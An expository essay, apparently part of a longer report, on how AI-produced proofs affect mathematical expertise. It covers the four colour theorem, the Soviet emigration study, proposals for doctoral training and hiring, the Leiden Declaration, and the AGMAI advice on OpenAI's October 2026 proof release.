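Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so it would be enough to handle one with exactly five in the same way. Kempe thought he had done so, but Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later. The correct proofs use a list of larger arrangements of countries instead. They show that every map contains an arrangement on the list, and that each one can be used to shrink the map and colour it step by step. Appel and Haken's list had 1,482 arrangements, and a simpler proof in 1997 used 633. Georges Gonthier later produced a formal proof, which settled any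 doubts about correctness.

Fifty years after the four color theorem was first proved, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger proof in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. Earlier proofs guaranteed one useful arrangement of countries somewhere in a map, in a region where countries have fewer than six neighbours on average, a kind of positive curvature. The new proof also guarantees arrangements in large "flat" regions, where the curvature is zero, and so almost anywhere. The number of separate arrangements grows in proportion to the size of the map.

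The difference makes colouring large maps faster. A program based on the old proofs removed a fixed number of countries at each step and had to go through the whole map every time, so colouring n countries took about n² operations. The new method removes a fixed fraction of the map in each round and takes about n log n. For a million countries, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

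People now understand the proof better, in the sense that they can extend it and use it to solve new problems. But nobody has found a proof that a person could check without a computer. Inoue and colleagues use more than 8,200 arrangements, which no person needs to look at, and their programs handle over 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups. They write that they want to explain why the arrangements must exist, and that people should read and check everything except the running of the programs. Their explanation covers the design of the search, but not why each of the thousands of cases comes out right, and there may be no explanation of that shorter than the calculation.

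Experts on the four colour theorem did not see their careers suffer as experts in foliations did, because the computer had settled only one question and left plenty of related ones open, including how to colour a particular map quickly. The theorem is therefore good evidence of how people live with one opaque proof, but not of what hundreds at once would do.

### When the Soviet mathematicians arrived

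The best measurements of a sudden influx of mathematical results come from the end of the Soviet Union. For decades Soviet authorities had restricted contact with the West, and mathematicians on the two sides had specialized in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 40% more papers than Americans on integral equations, but only 6% as many in statistics. After the Soviet collapse, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. About 30% settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary by NBER, an American economic research organization.

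Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used the collapse as a natural experiment. American mathematicians had chosen their subjects without expecting Soviet competition, so the economists could compare those who worked on typically Soviet subjects with those who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups published ten papers per decade before 1992, and that afterwards the group working on Soviet subjects published six and the other group nine. The drop of one paper in the second group may reflect something that affected everyone, so the additional drop of three in the first group is the estimated effect of the competition.

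Borjas and Doran found that the American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. They were less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole produced much more than it would have without the émigrés.

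The émigrés also affected the next generation. Students they advised had more productive careers than other students at the same universities. But students of Americans in Soviet-like fields did worse, and their losses outweighed those gains.

This happened even though many Americans were delighted with the new ideas. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that the Soviet visits had "been fantastic". An excellent colleague's ideas can help a mathematician even if that colleague takes the job or journal space she needed. Borjas and Doran compared countries that received many émigrés with countries that received few, and concluded that competition for jobs and for publication both mattered. AI results also compete for journal space and readers' attention, although an AI doesn't apply for professorships.

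However, papers and citations are an imperfect measure of expertise. A mathematician who publishes less may understand more than before, especially if she has spent the time learning what the Soviets knew. The results show that people lost positions and produced less, but they are only indirect evidence that anyone lost skill.

### Why expertise disappears

A shortage of open problems only partly explains why mathematicians left these fields. Foliations and invariant theory both still had important open questions when mathematicians abandoned them. The classification of finite simple groups came closest to finishing its main task, but even there, as Solomon notes, working out all the ways to assemble simple groups into larger ones is daunting and perhaps infeasible. The specialists lost a central problem that had given their work direction and attracted students.

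Loss of rewards has the strongest evidence, and it acts quickly. Mathematicians began leaving foliations within a couple of years. The Soviet case also suggests that good explanations can't make up for lost rewards. The émigrés were there in person to explain their work, and the Americans who suffered most were those best prepared to understand it. In 1992 a mathematician facing too much competition in differential equations could, at least in principle, turn to a subject such as algebraic geometry, in which Soviet mathematicians were weak. That option may not exist with AI, since OpenAI's October release covered many fields on the same day.

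Poor exposition mainly keeps newcomers out. Established specialists in foliations shared much of Thurston's background, while students had to acquire it from papers that didn't explain it. Writing better exposition is slow and brings little credit, as the mathematicians who wrote the second classification proof found. AI might speed up this work, but someone would still need a reason to read the result.

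Every field loses its older members, which does no lasting harm if they have taught younger ones. Retirement becomes dangerous when poor rewards or unreadable papers have already stopped recruitment, though the field can look healthy for decades because its experts are still publishing. The group theorists had about thirty years to write down what they knew. If an AI found a proof and nobody has read it, no one has unwritten knowledge of it to record, so people have to build the expertise for the first time.

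## Proposals for training mathematicians and publishing AI results

In 2026 mathematicians proposed many changes to doctoral training, hiring, journals and the way companies release AI proofs. The changes were meant to keep expertise from disappearing as it had in foliations and invariant theory. Much of the case for them depends on a claim about what mathematics is for, which mathematicians dispute.

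### Whether solving problems is the aim

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog. They wrote that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Their best argument is that when a machine supplies the answer, the work that used to accompany a solution no longer has to happen. Anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems for students mainly to develop their skills. The medallists accept that AI could speed up genuine study, but they fear that its ideas will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing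 to develop them.

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics is in crisis but didn't sign the letter. He described a spectrum of attitudes, from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand and solve problems to get there. He thought the letter could be read as telling a large fraction of mathematicians, including him, that they had the wrong temperament. If he is right about mathematicians' motives, good explanations of AI proofs would make up for only part of the loss, because people who wanted to solve the problems themselves would still have missed their chance.

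His fears are otherwise close to those of the medallists. Gamburd reports that in July Gowers wrote of "the possible destruction of mathematical culture", in which AI produces mathematics with no corresponding community of human experts.

The mathematician David Bessis had gone further in April, arguing in his essay *The fall of the theorem economy* that theorems were never the product of mathematics. Tao cites the essay on the need to move away from an economy based primarily on generating proofs. The comparison with an economy fits because theorems could serve as a currency only while they were hard to produce, and a $12 query can now produce some of them. But for some purposes the theorem is the product, as with Miller's test for prime numbers.

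Some mathematicians want to put certain problems off limits to AI so that people can still solve them. In *AI and Mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Juhász (2026) argues against this. He imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but prefer to run the experiments themselves because they learn from them. When a mathematical problem matters to the public, refusing a faster way to solve it makes other people wait longer for the solution. Mathematicians will find it hard to explain why they study problems that don't matter to the public.

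The comparison with a cure is strongest for theorems that people can use without understanding them. It is weaker for problems valued mainly for the ideas people expected to find while solving them, although a readable AI proof may contain those ideas too. Juhász also wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics. Unsolved problems aren't essential for that, as Gowers's childhood work on cubes showed.

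All these positions leave people some work, if only explaining what AI has found, but AI may surpass people at this work too. Tao thinks AI will become considerably better at exposition if its other abilities keep growing, and Juhász thinks it may soon be good at building theories. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. He argues that human understanding can deepen even then, but could plausibly stall if universities don't adapt.

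A mathematician who gives up proving theorems to write about them may therefore have only postponed her problem. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, replies that people should keep these abilities even if machines have better ones. Autopilots do much of the flying, but airlines still rely on highly trained pilots because someone has to be able to step in. He also thinks people who can't question the answers they receive have given up control over what they believe.

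The comparison with pilots fits formally verified proofs least well, because a program already catches the errors. People still have to check the formal statement, but that may not take many of them. Koberda's argument also leaves open who would pay them, which was Häggström's concern. As a partial answer, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) note in *Mathematics of the Future* that donors have endowed a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and that universities generally can't spend that money on anything else.

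### What doctoral students should do without AI

Until recently, a department could infer from a strong thesis that its author knew the field and could do research. Now an AI might have found the proof, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether one did. Koberda wants to prevent universities from training people who can obtain theorems but can't judge them.

He distinguishes between productive and premature offloading of work to a machine. Offloading is productive when it removes drudgery without weakening the skills a person's judgement depends on. It is premature when the person would have acquired the skill by doing the task. The same task can be either, depending on who hands it over. Tao asked a chatbot to confirm several calculations for his account of the Jacobian counterexample, which left him more time to look for the idea behind it. A student still learning to compute determinants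 would miss practice she needs if she did the same.

Koberda therefore suggests that students work in two modes. In independent mode, they would work without AI while developing or demonstrating a particular ability. In augmented mode, they could use AI freely in their research, often with their supervisors' encouragement.

This proposal has more evidence behind it than most. School students in Turkey and programmers learning a new library did worse on unaided tests after practising with AI. The Turkish students didn't notice, so departments probably can't rely on students to tell when they are offloading too early. But none of these trials followed doctoral students, and Koberda expects that working out where to draw the line will take evidence and many years of experience.

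Koberda would also change the thesis. It would normally still contain an original result, but the student would also have to explain how the problem arose, which approaches failed and what other mathematicians should learn from the work. She would say which tasks she gave to machines and how she checked the results. The oral defence would count for more. Examiners might change a hypothesis and ask what goes wrong, or ask her to reconstruct part of a proof. These questions test much the same abilities that Avigad counts as understanding. Koberda warns that personality, language and disability affect how people perform under questioning, so he wants examiners to consider other evidence too.

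Koberda reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has already stopped taking graduate students. Tsimerman worries that a conventional project begun now could prepare a student for a career that may no longer exist in recognizable form.

### Examinations that test judgement

Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, would keep the existing exams but change some of the questions, because he is concerned that students can now produce fluent mathematics without being able to tell whether it is right. US doctoral students usually have to pass written qualifying exams before they concentrate on research. He suggests that questions testing judgement make up 20% to 30% of such an exam, and that AI normally be banned from the exam room.

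One of his sample questions is about a sequence of functions that approaches a limit at every point and whose integrals also converge. A student claims the sequence must converge uniformly, meaning the functions eventually get close to the limit everywhere at once. The candidate has to evaluate the claim, give a counterexample if it is false, and state a similar theorem that is true.

The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. At any x below 1 the powers shrink towards 0, and so do their integrals, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But every power is close to 1 when x is close enough to 1. For example, 0.99¹⁰ and 0.999¹⁰⁰ are both about 0.90.

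The candidate could choose Dini's theorem as the true theorem. If continuous functions on a closed, bounded interval decrease at every point towards a continuous limit, they converge uniformly. The powers of x on the interval from 0 to 1 meet every condition except continuity of the limit, which jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. A candidate who points this out shows that she knows why the condition is needed.

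Earlier experiments suggest that questions of this kind measure a real skill, since the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study were much better than first-year students at rejecting a faulty argument. The short training in self-explanation also helped students read proofs better. Nobody has tested whether adding such questions to a qualifying exam produces better mathematicians, and Glickenstein notes that there is little evidence about what works in these exams.

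But many universities already have rules about AI, and Glickenstein surveys some of them. Notre Dame's mathematics department bans AI-generated content from comprehensive exams and dissertations unless the student has approval. Oxford's Mathematical Institute lets master's students use AI to search the literature and correct their grammar, but not to write substantial parts of a dissertation. At Georgia and Arizona State, each student's committee decides what to allow.

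Most of these rules depend on students' honesty, which is a weakness. Some people in the pilot of the programming experiment used AI despite being told not to. Glickenstein and Koberda both want examiners to rely more on oral examinations, partly because students can't hand them over to a chatbot in the same way.

Departments are still discussing larger changes to their doctoral programmes. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a September meeting of 24 mathematicians, who offered their recommendations as a starting point for each department.

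### Hiring and credit

Papers have also become weaker evidence in hiring. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one respondent asks how committees will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers".

Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, want hiring committees to spend more time with candidates and to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, and less on papers alone. This would protect able people whose papers no longer prove their ability. It would also weaken what they call an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians' standing depends on their publications and on who proved a theorem first. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) similarly proposes that anyone hired as a mathematician should have contributed to human understanding and be excellent at communicating it.

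Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry worked out more detailed advice at a second Harvard meeting on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, formalizing mathematics, asking good questions and working on shared projects. Applicants might submit explanatory videos, and departments might accept research statements that leave out future plans. A mathematician who had made real progress on a problem would keep credit for it even if an AI later produced the same work.

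The participants also want to change citation practice so that mathematicians who use a theorem cite the account of it that is most helpful to readers, which may not be the first proof. Committees often look at citations, so the writer of a good explanation could benefit for decades.

Tao had made the same general case in August. He wants mathematicians to care less about who was first and more about exposition, refereeing and putting results into their final form. He suggests publishing a result only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. It is harder to rely on AI in a talk than in a written explanation, because the audience can ask questions.

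Two past cases support the diagnosis behind these proposals. Thurston thought a lack of credit helped drive mathematicians out of foliations. It also made it hard to recruit people for the second proof of the classification of finite simple groups. But neither case shows that departments can create prestige by changing their hiring criteria. *The Dialectical Theorem* notes that the coming hiring seasons will show what committees actually value.

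Koberda also warns that senior mathematicians could use the new criteria to favour their own students, because judgement and taste are harder to assess than a list of theorems. An unknown mathematician could once get a famous department's attention by proving a hard theorem, but may find it much harder to get that attention by having good taste. He therefore wants several independent people to evaluate each candidate, using standards that are as open as possible.

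### Rules for authors

The most widely supported proposal is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published in June 2026 after a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The group wanted to keep plausible errors out of the literature and stop AI systems from using people's ideas without credit. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, try to find the sources of an AI's ideas, and take full responsibility for what they publish. It also wants only people to receive credit, and wants results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals and books. It suggests that professional organizations might require a human description of the central arguments in an AI proof.

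The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Signatures don't show how many people follow it, but some authors disclose their use of AI in detail. Tao reports that AI helped him search the literature, draw diagrams and turn his lecture slides into an essay. Glickenstein used AI to draft some of the prose in his proposals, then reviewed and revised it. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer traces the sources of AI-generated ideas and rewrites the text in his own words.

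Giving credit only to people is more controversial. *From Solvers to Research* lists Gowers among those who question it as a strict rule. It seems odd to treat someone as the author of a proof she got from one prompt and can't follow. Gamburd reports that Gowers would give more credit to people who explain machine results and connect them to the rest of mathematics than to people who generate them. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman makes a more general criticism, admiring the document's values but thinking its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics.

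A Dutch plan shares the declaration's emphasis on human responsibility. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, argue that people must remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and vouching for its correctness. They put a draft of the plan up for discussion at a workshop on 4 December.

### Releasing proofs that nobody understands

Rules for authors are of little help when a company has hundreds of proofs and nobody who understands them. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they decided to set up an independent group instead.

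The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The members include Hairer, who signed the medallists' letter, and Gowers, who did not, so mathematicians who disagree about the aims of their subject can still work together on how to release results.

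The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. AGMAI objects to the unequal access, so its request differs from keeping problems unsolved, which Juhász opposes.

If a company continues anyway and a mathematician understands the proof, the group says that mathematician should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands the proof, the company should release it as soon as possible, with enough information for others to study it, and help pay for that study. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money. Releasing a proof that nobody understands is compatible with Tao's rule about talks if the rule applies to journals,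 since a company can put a proof in a public archive before anyone can explain it.

OpenAI released its results on 6 October, a week after AGMAI published this advice, and followed some of it. The table draws on Leech and colleagues, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *OpenAI公開AI數學證明，AGMAI說明後續評議原則*), and reactions to the release.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Write each proof up in the style of a normal paper | Published write-ups that Avigad and colleagues found mostly impenetrable |
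| Use a scholarly archive that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning | Did so for ten of the proofs |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
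| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised money for workshops |

It is hard to know how much of this OpenAI would have done without the advice. OpenAI did not follow AGMAI's opening request, and after the release other researchers still had no access to the model that produced the results. AGMAI said the same day that giving advice did not mean it endorsed how OpenAI had obtained the results.

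The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) rejected the release altogether. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If specialists followed that advice, they would avoid lending the company their reputations, but the proofs would remain public and fewer people would explain them.

Paying people to study AI proofs is also untested. Mathematicians explained the Jacobian counterexample and the 3-SAT algorithm quickly without such a scheme, because many of them wanted to know how the results worked. AGMAI suggests that support should depend on a result's importance and complexity. Important results attract readers anyway, so the money might help most with long proofs in small fields, where a specialist may need months she can't otherwise spare.

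### Hints before solutions

A company could announce that it has solved a problem, publish a hint, and wait a few months before releasing the proof. Research on learning suggests that students learn less from an answer if they see it before trying the question. Lovász's book similarly gives readers a hint before the full solution.

No mathematical organization seems to have proposed this, and AGMAI instead calls for release as soon as possible. OpenAI did announce its results 15 days before publishing them, but without details that could have served as hints.

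AGMAI also opposed a later delay with a different purpose. OpenAI had held back a further release until its Lean formalization was complete, and had asked certain scientists to lead the work on it. The group replied that everyone should have the same access, in a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon on 27 October. OpenAI had said the formalization was finished, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason to wait.

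A strong objection to any delay in publishing a proof is that it is unfair, because the people who already have the proof can build on it while others can't. A delay would also postpone any practical benefits. And it would do little to help specialists who have worked on the problem for years, since they know where their attempts failed.

Newcomers might gain more from a hint than from the full proof. A company could publish the proof with a separate page of hints, so that readers could choose which to open first and nobody would have to wait for the proof. But many would probably go straight to the proof, just as the chess players who could ask for the best move did so more and more often.

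A company with hundreds of results could test whether hints help by writing them for a random half of its proofs. A year later, it could compare how many proofs from each half a mathematician outside the company can explain in a talk.
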